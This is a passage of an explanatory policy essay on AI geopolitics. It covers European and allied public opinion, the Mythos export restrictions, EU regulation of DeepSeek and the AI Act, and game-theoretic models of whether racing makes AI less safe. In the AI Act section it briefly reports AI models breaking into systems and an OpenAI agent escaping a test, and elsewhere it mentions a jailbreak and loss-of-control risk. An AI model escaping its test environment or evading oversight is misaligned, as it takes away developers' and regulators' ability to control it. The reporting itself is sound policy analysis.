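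Most of those who distrusted American models were still using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. More than three-quarters of all respondents said it was important to keep their data inside their own country, but they didn't have to give anything up to say so. Their choice of chatbot is better evidence of how much inconvenience they will accept to keep their data there.

People's fear of AI did not depend on which country's AI it was. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* lists loss of human control over advanced systems, lost jobs and misuse among the most common worries in the Public First poll. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, majorities in nearly every country polled also supported a pause in AI development. A government that treated AI only as a choice between the United States and China would miss these concerns.

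### Poland, Spain and allies outside Europe

European averages hide large differences between countries. Poland and Spain are near the two extremes in Cluster17's poll.

| | Spain | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Call the United States a close ally or partner | 30 per cent | 58 per cent |
| Call the United States primarily a threat | 51 per cent | 13 per cent |
| Call China primarily a threat | 25 per cent | 37 per cent |
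| Trust American technology companies with personal data | 14 per cent | 38 per cent |
| Trust Chinese technology companies with personal data | 6 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Want more European self-reliance even at a higher economic cost | 94 per cent | 89 per cent |

Geography, rather than anything about AI, probably explains much of this. In the same poll, 92 per cent of Poles called Russia a threat, and Poland relies on American forces to deter it. Spain is far from Russia, and Dell'Anna notes that its government openly condemned the American attack on Iran.

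Poles were also the most trusting of Chinese companies, so the alliance with America doesn't fully explain their higher trust in American ones. Despite that trust, nearly nine in ten wanted Europe to depend less on other major powers. They had some reason to, since the Biden administration's tiered chip rules had left Poland out of the group of closest allies.

Opinion is divided within countries too. In Pew's survey, 45 per cent of Spaniards on the political right trusted the United States to regulate AI, against 21 per cent on the left. Trust in China to regulate AI varied even more by age, from 54 per cent of Spaniards under 35 to 21 per cent of those aged 50 and over. Future Spanish governments may find it easier to work with Chinese suppliers if young people keep these views, although opinions often change with age.

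The preference for America is clearer among Asian allies. At least half of South Koreans trusted the United States to regulate AI, while only 7 per cent of Japanese trusted China to. Most Japanese also saw the United States as the leader in AI. By contrast, a majority of Canadians trusted the EU to regulate AI, and more Canadians named China than the United States as the leader.

Australians now trust the United States and China about equally on foreign policy in general. According to the Lowy Institute's *Trust in China*, 28 per cent trusted China in 2026 to act responsibly in the world, up eight points in a year and three points behind the United States. The Lowy Institute's *2026 Report* (2026) shows that more Australians had no trust at all in the United States (38 per cent) than in China (29 per cent).

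China has gained little from Europeans' falling trust in the United States. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *European Trust in the U.S. Falls as Skepticism Toward China Persists* compares surveys from September 2024, September 2025 and March 2026. It found that trust in Washington had fallen sharply, but Europeans remained deeply sceptical of China and wanted to depend on it less, even at an economic cost. Britain and Canada had gained ground as preferred partners instead.

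### Europe waits for Mythos

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 but gave some organisations early access. The European Commission, the EU's executive, was not among them and had to negotiate for access to a model that could find flaws in software European banks, hospitals and ministries use.

On 1 June the Commission confirmed that it had reached an agreement. Anthropic had told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission to share Mythos, according to the trade news site PPC Land, which draws on CNBC's reporting. People familiar with the talks told CNBC that Washington opposed sharing the model widely with foreign governments because it wanted to remain dominant in AI. Washington could also have argued for limiting access even among allies because each additional user makes it harder to keep a dangerous model from leaking. But Washington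 had not kept every such model from Europe. OpenAI had already given the Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, its own model for security work, in May.

Less than two weeks after the agreement, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its new Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States" (quoted in Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026) and made no exception for allies. The Next Web (2026) reports that European users lost access without notice or a date for its return. The British prime minister's office asked the White House to exempt Britain and was told there was "zero chance". Washington began relaxing the order in late June, starting with American organisations (Euronews, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations*,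 2026).

The Commission first responded cautiously, saying that it was assessing the effect on European users and that such controls "should not be discriminatory" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). By the following Monday, it was citing the order as further proof that the EU needed technological autonomy (Jones, 2026, *US clampdown on Anthropic models sends EU sovereignty surge into overdrive*).

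Politicians who agree on little else called for AI sovereignty. *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) lists the French centrist Gabriel Attal, the French nationalist Jordan Bardella and the Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders among them. Supporters of right-wing populist parties in Europe are generally more likely than other Europeans to trust the United States to regulate AI, so Washington had annoyed some of the Europeans who were more likely to support it.

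ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September. Selected partners had received it three months earlier, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, The New Indian Express reported in *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

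This delay was a safety problem as well as a diplomatic one. Open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones on narrow cyber tasks, so a defender who waited three months for the best model would lose much of their head start over attackers in finding flaws. American policy was meant to keep a dangerous tool from enemies, but it also slowed people defending allied networks.

The June order is weaker evidence that Washington would use AI to coerce Europe. Officials were reacting to an apparent jailbreak, and Americans lost access too, because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. AI developers may gain that ability. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises them to consider whether they need internal controls for evaluating nationality. Such checks would let a company keep serving Americans during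 the next order. They would also make it much easier for an American government to cut off foreigners alone, since American customers would not be complaining.

In a survey reported in August, three-quarters of European businesses said they feared an American "kill switch" as much as a ransomware attack (TechRadar's *75% of European businesses fear a US tech kill switch*). Ransomware attacks happen every week, while the June order lasted 18 days and affected two models, so the answers are a better measure of how worried businesses are than of how likely a shutdown is. Businesses are still right to plan for both, because either could stop them working overnight.

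### Restrictions on Chinese AI

Allied governments have acted against Chinese AI mainly to protect data. On 30 January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released R1, Italy's data protection authority became the first to act when it ordered the company to stop processing Italians' personal data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it.

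The same authority had blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, also over personal data, and let it return about a month later after OpenAI made changes. It treated the American and Chinese companies in much the same way, so rivalry with China does not explain its decision on DeepSeek well. The outcomes differed because OpenAI accepted that the law applied to it. Italy's competition authority later investigated whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false. That case was about how the model behaved and ended when DeepSeek promised better warnings.

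In February 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator had DeepSeek temporarily suspend new downloads of its app. The regulator later found that the company had sent users' data abroad without their consent. The app returned to Korean app stores in April after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy. Canada restricted DeepSeek only on government devices because it was worried about its officials' data rather than the public's.

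These measures all concern the service that DeepSeek runs on its own computers. A European company can still download DeepSeek's parameters and run the model itself, which keeps its data out of China and protects it from a sudden cut-off. Europeans worry about both their data and cut-offs when they use American AI, and a downloaded Chinese model is safer in those two respects.

The remaining risks are harder for a data protection authority to deal with. A downloaded model keeps its political censorship and its vulnerability to hijacking. Banning the app protects the privacy of people who chat with it, but doesn't protect a business that has built a hijackable agent into its software. To address that risk, European governments would need security tests, which should also cover American and European models.

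### The AI Act and its delays

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, applies to any company that offers AI in the EU, wherever it is based. It has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order.

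The delays affect the duties for high-risk uses of AI. Most of these were due to begin in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, in August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for regulated products by up to a year and the others by up to 16 months. The EU reached a deal on the deadlines in May 2026, according to PPC Land. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

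Officials gave a practical reason for the delay: the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. European businesses had also lobbied for it. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the Commission that Europe was falling behind the United States and China and that its digital rules were part of the problem. The following July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. They were making a version of the race argument in which Europe is in third place and the United States is a rival alongside China.

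The United States also put pressure on Europe. Vice President Vance attacked European regulation in Paris in February 2025, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in November that Europe should change its digital rules if it wanted lower tariffs on steel. But Lutnick spoke a few days after the Commission published its proposal. The EU also delayed the rules that European manufacturers, banks and employers most wanted delayed, and kept those that most affect American frontier developers. If Washington had been the main influence, the EU would more likely have done the opposite.

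The rules for powerful models soon had their first test. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, announced that its AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about that summer's break-ins by their models. The office acted after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting. Virkkunen said that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

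Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the law exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and the OpenAI agent, at least, had escaped from a test. If the exemption applies, the Act has a large gap, because a model can do serious damage before anyone sells it. If it does not, a European regulator can question American companies about a loss of control that the American government reviews only with the companies' consent.

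Europe therefore first used these powers against American companies over safety, while its actions against DeepSeek were mostly over data. This difference is weak evidence of which country's AI is more dangerous, because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents, and a company that disclosed nothing would give the AI Office less to ask about. Chinese developers rarely publish safety reports, so they could escape scrutiny unless the AI Office also tests models itself.

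### Britain moves closer to Washington

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety in 2023 and set up the first government institute to test frontier models. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Britain and the United States refused to sign a joint statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. China, the EU, Canada, Japan and South Korea signed it. The British government said the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

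That same week, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The United States made a similar change to its own institute four months later.

Britain may have been trying to please the Trump administration, whose vice president had mocked concern about safety in Paris days earlier. Still, the government's complaint about the statement was reasonable, since a text that dozens of countries could sign was bound to be vague. The institute has continued to do safety work under its new name, such as its tests of Kimi K3 in 2026. But Britain gave up official work on bias, which affects people whether or not an enemy is involved.

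### Aligning, building or dealing with both

Britain is the best test of whether an ally gains by staying close to Washington. It had access to Mythos before the EU did, according to The Next Web, and its testers work alongside American ones. These benefits are considerable, because an institute that can examine a model early can warn its country's banks and hospitals. But when Britain asked for an exemption in June, its closeness to Washington didn't help. Staying close seems to help an ally when Washington has time to consider its allies, but not in an emergency, when the ally needs help most.

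An ally can align with the United States on AI and keep its own rules. South Korea depends on American troops, and its people are more willing than most Europeans to trust the United States on AI, yet its broad AI law took effect in January 2026. Washington could also make alignment more attractive. Reiners (2026) argues in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that the brief shutdown increased Europe's desire for sovereignty and that American policy could reduce it again. A public commitment to give allies notice before a cut-off, or to exempt their cyber defenders, would be an easy first step.

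The second response is digital sovereignty, a state's ability to run essential digital services without depending on a foreign government or company. The shutdown strengthened an existing policy. On 3 June, nine days before the order against Anthropic, the Commission had published a package of measures to reduce reliance on American technology companies (PYMNTS's *EU Unveils Tech Sovereignty Plan to Reduce Reliance on US Providers* (2026)).

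The idea is popular. In Cluster17's poll, 87 per cent of respondents wanted Europe to be more self-reliant "even if that comes at a higher economic cost", though Cluster17 did not specify how high the cost would be. Adshead (2026), in *Data dive*, asks whether state-led industrial policy can close a revenue gap of $2 trillion. A European model would also need chips designed in America, which Washington could withhold as well. Europe has some leverage because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, but using that leverage would hurt everyone who buys those chips, including Europeans.

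Complete independence is therefore a poor goal for the next few years, but partial independence is achievable. A hospital or tax office could use an American model for everyday work and keep a weaker open-weight model on a European server, good enough to keep working with if it lost access to the American one. This would not give ENISA an equivalent of Mythos, since no open model matches the frontier. But it would make a cut-off an inconvenience for most users instead of a crisis, so anyone threatening one would have less to gain.

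The third response is to deal with both powers, buying whichever AI suits each task. European governments show little sign of wanting this as a strategy. Eva Seiwert, an analyst at the China research institute MERICS, told Dell'Anna that she did not expect European policymakers to turn to China as a substitute for the United States, but thought limited cooperation would continue. Voters would also be hard to persuade, as only 7 per cent of people in the six countries Cluster17 surveyed trust Chinese technology companies with their data.

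Companies can deal with both the United States and China more easily than governments can, because downloading a Chinese model involves no alliance and may cost less. A cautious European hospital that keeps an open-weight model in reserve, in case Washington restricts access to American AI, might well choose a Chinese one unless Mistral or an American developer offers one as good. The Chinese model could contain Beijing's censorship and might be easier for attackers to hijack. Independent testing could show how serious those weaknesses were, and European governments could afford such tests long before they could afford a frontier model of their own.

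## Does racing make AI less safe?

Supporters of a race with China argue that an American lead would give developers time to make AI safe. Critics answer that racing uses up that time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model from which both conclusions follow.

### A race between two teams

In the model, teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

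Winning safely is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a rival whose AI causes no disaster is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting its rival to overtake it by skipping precautions. The rival has two options:

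- It can undercut the leader. To win, it must choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Its AI then works with a probability of about *s* − Δ, which is also what this option is worth.
- It can concede. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the rival values that outcome at 1 − *e*, so conceding is worth *s*(1 − *e*).

The rival gains nothing by undercutting as long as *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* > 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result without the algebra.

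| | Bitter rivals (*e* = 1) | Milder rivals (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Lead of 0.2** | Safety 0.2, disaster 80 per cent | Safety 0.4, disaster 60 per cent |
| **Lead of 0.4** | Safety 0.4, disaster 60 per cent | Safety 0.8, disaster 20 per cent |

In the top right cell, the rival gets 0.2 whether it undercuts (0.4 − 0.2) or concedes (0.4 × 0.5).

In the model, a hostile relationship lowers safety, as critics of race framing say, and a larger lead raises it, as hawks say. The direction of these effects is more useful than the percentages, which are not forecasts. Nobody knows how to convert a lead of six to nine months into a value of Δ.

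### A bigger lead or a less hostile rival

In the model, doubling the lead improves safety as much as halving the enmity, so the model gives no reason to prefer one approach over the other. But a single policy can change both. Suppose export controls increase the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.3 but also persuade the rival that the leader wants to crush it, which raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.75. Safety stays at 0.4. Controls make the leader safer only if they increase the lead proportionally more than they increase the enmity, and no one has measured either change.

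Armstrong and colleagues assume that both teams feel the same enmity, but the calculation above uses only the rival's, because the rival decides whether to undercut. If America leads, its safety depends on how much China fears an American victory. American talk of "dominance" could therefore make American AI less safe by alarming Beijing, even if it changed nobody's mind in Washington. But American actions might alarm Beijing just as much, in which case gentler speeches would achieve little.

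The hawks' half of the result depends on the generous assumption that the leader uses its whole lead for safety, because the lead has no other use in the model. In reality, a company can also use a lead to win customers, and a government can use one to build weapons. A lead therefore makes caution easier but doesn't guarantee it. Anthropic did use some of its lead for safety in April 2026, when it withheld Mythos from the public. But President Trump refused to slow development that September, while American models were pulling further ahead of Chinese ones.

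A lead can even increase the danger if the country in second place can use a technology before it is safe. Armstrong and colleagues leave this out, since only the winner in their model builds anything. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of risky technology races between states, finds that the effect depends on the rival. A weak or only moderately hostile rival uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader, so keeping it behind reduces the risk. A very hostile rival that is close behind is willing to cut corners on safety to get ahead, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. This finding is awkward for American hawks, who usually describe China as both hostile and close behind.

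### When knowing more adds danger

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can be safer if they know less about each other. The table applies their formulas to two teams with randomly drawn capabilities.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bitter rivals (*e* = 1), capabilities from 0 to 2** | 0 per cent | 33 per cent | 42 per cent |
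| **Milder rivals (*e* = 0.5), capabilities from 0 to 0.5** | 50 per cent | 78 per cent | 67 per cent |

A team that doesn't know either team's capability can't tell whether cutting corners would help it win, so it has less reason to take the risk. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak. When both teams know each other's capability as well as their own, two strong teams will also take risks if they are closely matched. In the second row, openness is still safer than secrecy, because the teams are less hostile and differ less in skill.

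The highest score always wins in this model, so luck plays no part. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In its version, a state that is ahead by *d* after its precautions are deducted from its score wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins about 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1 and about 65 per cent of the time if *m* is 6. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the original one.

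Whether openness is more dangerous than secrecy depends on how much luck decides the race. When a small advantage hardly affects who wins, two states that know they are level have little reason to sacrifice safety for one. As luck matters more, states that keep their progress secret also become more careful, but more slowly, because those that suspect they are behind continue to take risks. For one pair of bitter rivals (*e* = 0.9), Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate that openness is more dangerous only if *m* is above about 6.

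Sharing information therefore helps most early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, and can do harm near the end, when everyone can see what it takes to win. A government that believes AGI is two years away and that a lead of a few months will settle the contest will cut corners on safety, even if it is wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress can add to the risk in this way.

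Both models let each side choose its precautions only once. Real developers watch each other for years and can change course, so what they learn about each other can also affect when they stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until they decide to stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit, because a firm that stops at that point knows its rival will see this and stop too. If the firms learn this too slowly, both may continue forever, which makes disaster certain in the model.

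Learning how strong a rival is can therefore make a race more dangerous, while learning that the rival has stopped can end it. But Fudenberg and Koh find that a firm able to detect quickly that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first. As detection gets faster, an early stop can at first become less likely, until detection is fast enough to make stopping worthwhile.

### Losing, war and loss of control

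Disaster is a single outcome in these models, but Rendall and colleagues distinguish three ways a race to superintelligence could go wrong for the country that starts it.

The United States could lose a race to superintelligence. China does not appear to be racing to build it yet, so an American race effort could prompt China to start racing and eventually win.

An AI race could provoke a war. Competition would speed up military automation and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A government that was falling behind might hand some nuclear decisions to machines. The Soviet "dead hand" launch system is a precedent. AI is also harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments could enter a confrontation each believing it was stronger, especially if one had secretly broken into the other's computers. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already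 a likely place for such a confrontation.

Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful that a country would deliberately attack a rival to stop its AI programme. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so officials may dismiss it as science fiction, and an attack would be risky because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. An attack would be more likely if one government could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

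Some scholars are less worried about the race. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), an essay collection from Perry World House and RAND, is about whether the uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself. In it, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between the great powers more stable. If the main danger is uncertainty about who is ahead, a shorter race would at least end that uncertainty sooner. Another contributor, James Fearon, expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If he is right, a country could survive coming second and would have much less reason to race or to attack the leader.

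The third risk is loss of control. A race leaves less time to work out how to align advanced AI and draws money and researchers away from the problem. It also increases the chance that the least careful developer decides the outcome for everyone. Suppose five developers each judge independently whether a dangerous system is safe to release, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance that at least one releases it is 41 per cent.

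Developers could lose control of AI even without a race, because alignment is a hard technical problem. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. A slower pace would not solve the problem, but it would give researchers more attempts at it before the systems became too powerful to correct.

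### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the hawks' own assumptions are reasons against racing. Hawks assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. But a Chinese government that understood this would see an American project as a threat to its survival, and would have reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was finished.

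Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for America to race without a serious risk of war:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but this contradicts the assumption that governments understand it.
- America might keep the project secret, but the project would probably be too large to hide.
- China might think it can win, but then the race is close and America may lose.

Katzke and Futerman apply the same reasoning to control. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the country that built it. It would bring a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew too fast for other countries to keep up, which is also when its makers would find it hardest to control. Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would be dangerous, because it would give the few people in charge of it more power than democratic institutions could easily check. Dario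 Amodei hoped that a lead in AI would produce an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's advantage when the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman point out how threatening this must sound in Beijing and Moscow.

Some researchers conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. In a trust dilemma, both prefer mutual restraint, and each races only if it expects the other to.

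Hawks and critics can agree on the logic of racing and still disagree about whether to race, because they disagree about the danger. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 0.6 to each country, sole victory is worth 1, and war or loss of control is worth 0. If a country that races alone has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding both disasters, racing is worth 0.9, and the country will be tempted to break any promise to hold back. If the chance is only 40 per cent, racing is worth 0.4, and the country does better to hold back as long as its rival does too. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, has sliders that let readers enter their own estimates.

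The trap applies only to those who want to race to superintelligence, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner and the congressional commission that recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. As Katzke and Futerman acknowledge, most American politicians want a general technological advantage over China, which doesn't require such a race. David Sacks's goal of a world that runs on American technology would not give China the same reason to go to war as a race to superintelligence would.

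A hawk could also accept the whole analysis and still want to race. In a trust dilemma, it makes sense to race if you expect your rival to, and no American president can be certain what China's leaders intend. Katzke and Futerman answer that the two sides should verify each other's restraint, so their conclusion depends on how well each side can do that.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In their 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to prevent a race between states that don't trust each other. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt and Wang had spent years urging America to compete harder with China. They called the proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state would make clear that it would sabotage any rival project that threatened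 to give its owner sole control of superintelligence. It might start with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Because each state would expect this, neither would try to dominate the other.

The three had good reason to look for such a scheme. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, they recalled the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They feared that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, such officials have an enmity above 1, meaning they would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Appeals to shared danger would not persuade them, but a threat to their data centres might.

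Critics doubt that the threat would work. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled an April 2025 essay "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a determined programme. They also find it hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. A training run for superintelligence may look much like one for next year's commercial model, whereas a missile launch is easy to recognise. A state could therefore start a war over a commercial model if it acted on suspicion, or respond too late if it waited for proof.

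Sabotage that partly succeeds could be worse than sabotage that fails. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.4 and enmity is 0.5, so safety is 0.8. If a cyberattack halves the lead and the resulting anger raises enmity to 1, safety falls to 0.2. Sabotage protects people only if it stops the project or if the threat of it keeps the project from starting.

A threat milder than attack might be enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that two competitors can sometimes keep each other to a pause just by being ready to speed up again if the other does. A mistaken accusation then reduces safety somewhat but does not start a war. This works only if both fear a catastrophe enough to want the pause to last.

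### The missile gap and the atomic bomb

Americans have misjudged a rival's progress before. In October 1957, the month the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and John F. Kennedy promised to close the "missile gap" when he ran for president in 1960. In 1961, Washington learned that the Soviet Union had 4 such missiles, compared with 40 in the United States, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues.

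Emery-Xu and colleagues present the episode as an example of the danger of secrecy. The United States built missiles quickly because it believed it was far behind, and it might not have done so if Moscow had credibly revealed its real strength. The false estimate may have helped to start the build-up, but the build-up continued after the United States learned the truth. By 1965, four years later, it had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles.

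The missile gap shows how fear can speed up a race, but it is weaker evidence on whether racing makes a technology less safe, because the main danger of the missiles was that someone would use them. The atomic bomb is a closer comparison. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. Physicists on the project showed that ignition was very unlikely, but Teller and some colleagues kept worrying until after the first test in 1945.

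American scientists hurried because they thought Germany might get the bomb first, though Germany was not close. Albert Einstein, who had written to President Roosevelt about the danger, later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing Daniel Ellsberg, add that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. The race made the scientists work faster than they otherwise would have, but it did not make them abandon safety altogether, since they checked the most frightening possibility before the test.

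Sam Altman's 2017 warning about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" resembles these cases, since researchers who looked for such a project in 2025 found no sign of one. But governments also underestimate rivals. Before Sputnik, the US government underestimated Soviet progress on satellites, and President Eisenhower gave the American programme a low priority. A government that assumed every warning about a rival was exaggerated would sometimes be badly surprised.

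### When a competitor goes first

Some AI developers have said they might change their safety requirements in response to a competitor's behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous abilities in its models, and said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had included a similar exception in its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protection.

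These clauses have a reasonable defence. Once anyone can use a dangerous model, a second company protects few people by withholding a similar one, and may lose the income that pays for its safety research. Both companies also attached conditions. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic said it would acknowledge the danger and press the American government to regulate.

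This exception becomes a problem when several companies have it. Armstrong and colleagues describe how teams in a race can keep reducing their precautions slightly in response to one another. A company that promises to stay a little safer than its least careful competitor will still become less safe whenever that competitor does. The company must also judge for itself whether it has met its own conditions, when it has most to gain from deciding that it has.

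A clause shows what a company has prepared for, but doesn't tell us what it will do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence about behaviour, from 338 people who played a simple race in pairs. In each round, a player chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which also paid more. Unsafe moves raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

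Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent were no more careful than those facing 60 per cent, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Their opponent's last move did. In the fullest analysis, the odds of a player making an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one.

The finding in the paper's title, a link between falling behind and unsafe play, is weaker. It was barely significant in one version of the full analysis and not significant in the other. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them. Each player risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. Still, the players' response to an opponent's unsafe move is the behaviour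 the companies' clauses allow for.

### Companies or states?

Neither company limited its exception to Chinese competitors, so another American company could also trigger it. This fits how the leading developers compete. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader's safety depends on its distance from whoever is second. Since Chinese models are months behind, if a leading American company slowed down alone, another American developer would overtake it long before a Chinese one caught up.

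The companies have also believed in a version of the dominance doctrine in which a company, rather than a country, gains a decisive lead. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

In most models, adding competitors makes the race more dangerous. The formula in *Racing to the Precipice* gives a 67 per cent chance of disaster for two teams and 83 per cent for five, assuming capabilities between 0 and 1, maximum enmity and full information. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. They find that the industry devotes more to speed as the number of firms grows. Once the industry passes a certain size, firms keep racing even though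 they would expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms race "because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well try to win. This could explain why executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions on building it. A rule that binds every company removes the pressure on each one to keep up with the others. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined in.

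But firms that care only about profit will accept more risk than the public would, because they count only their own lost profits and not the harm to anyone else. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* provides a way to calculate how much risk they would accept. Suppose two equal firms can each increase their profits by 20 per cent a year if both develop AI at full speed, and safety research advances at half that speed. Slowing to the pace of safety research would cut their profit growth to 10 per cent a year. They do better by slowing down together only if racing carries a risk of disaster of more than about 10 per cent a year.

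Secrecy makes it harder for companies to slow down together. In the same model, each firm can develop more capable systems internally before its rival sees them. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead by cheating, and makes it harder for each to trust the other. Today's leading developers also have unreleased models that are stronger than their public ones.

Governments contribute to this competition but are not its only cause. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that in a market with few firms, giving each firm more resources can reduce the risk, because they can then invest in both speed and safety. Tighter limits on China's chips could therefore lead Chinese developers to test less, although nobody has shown that this has happened.

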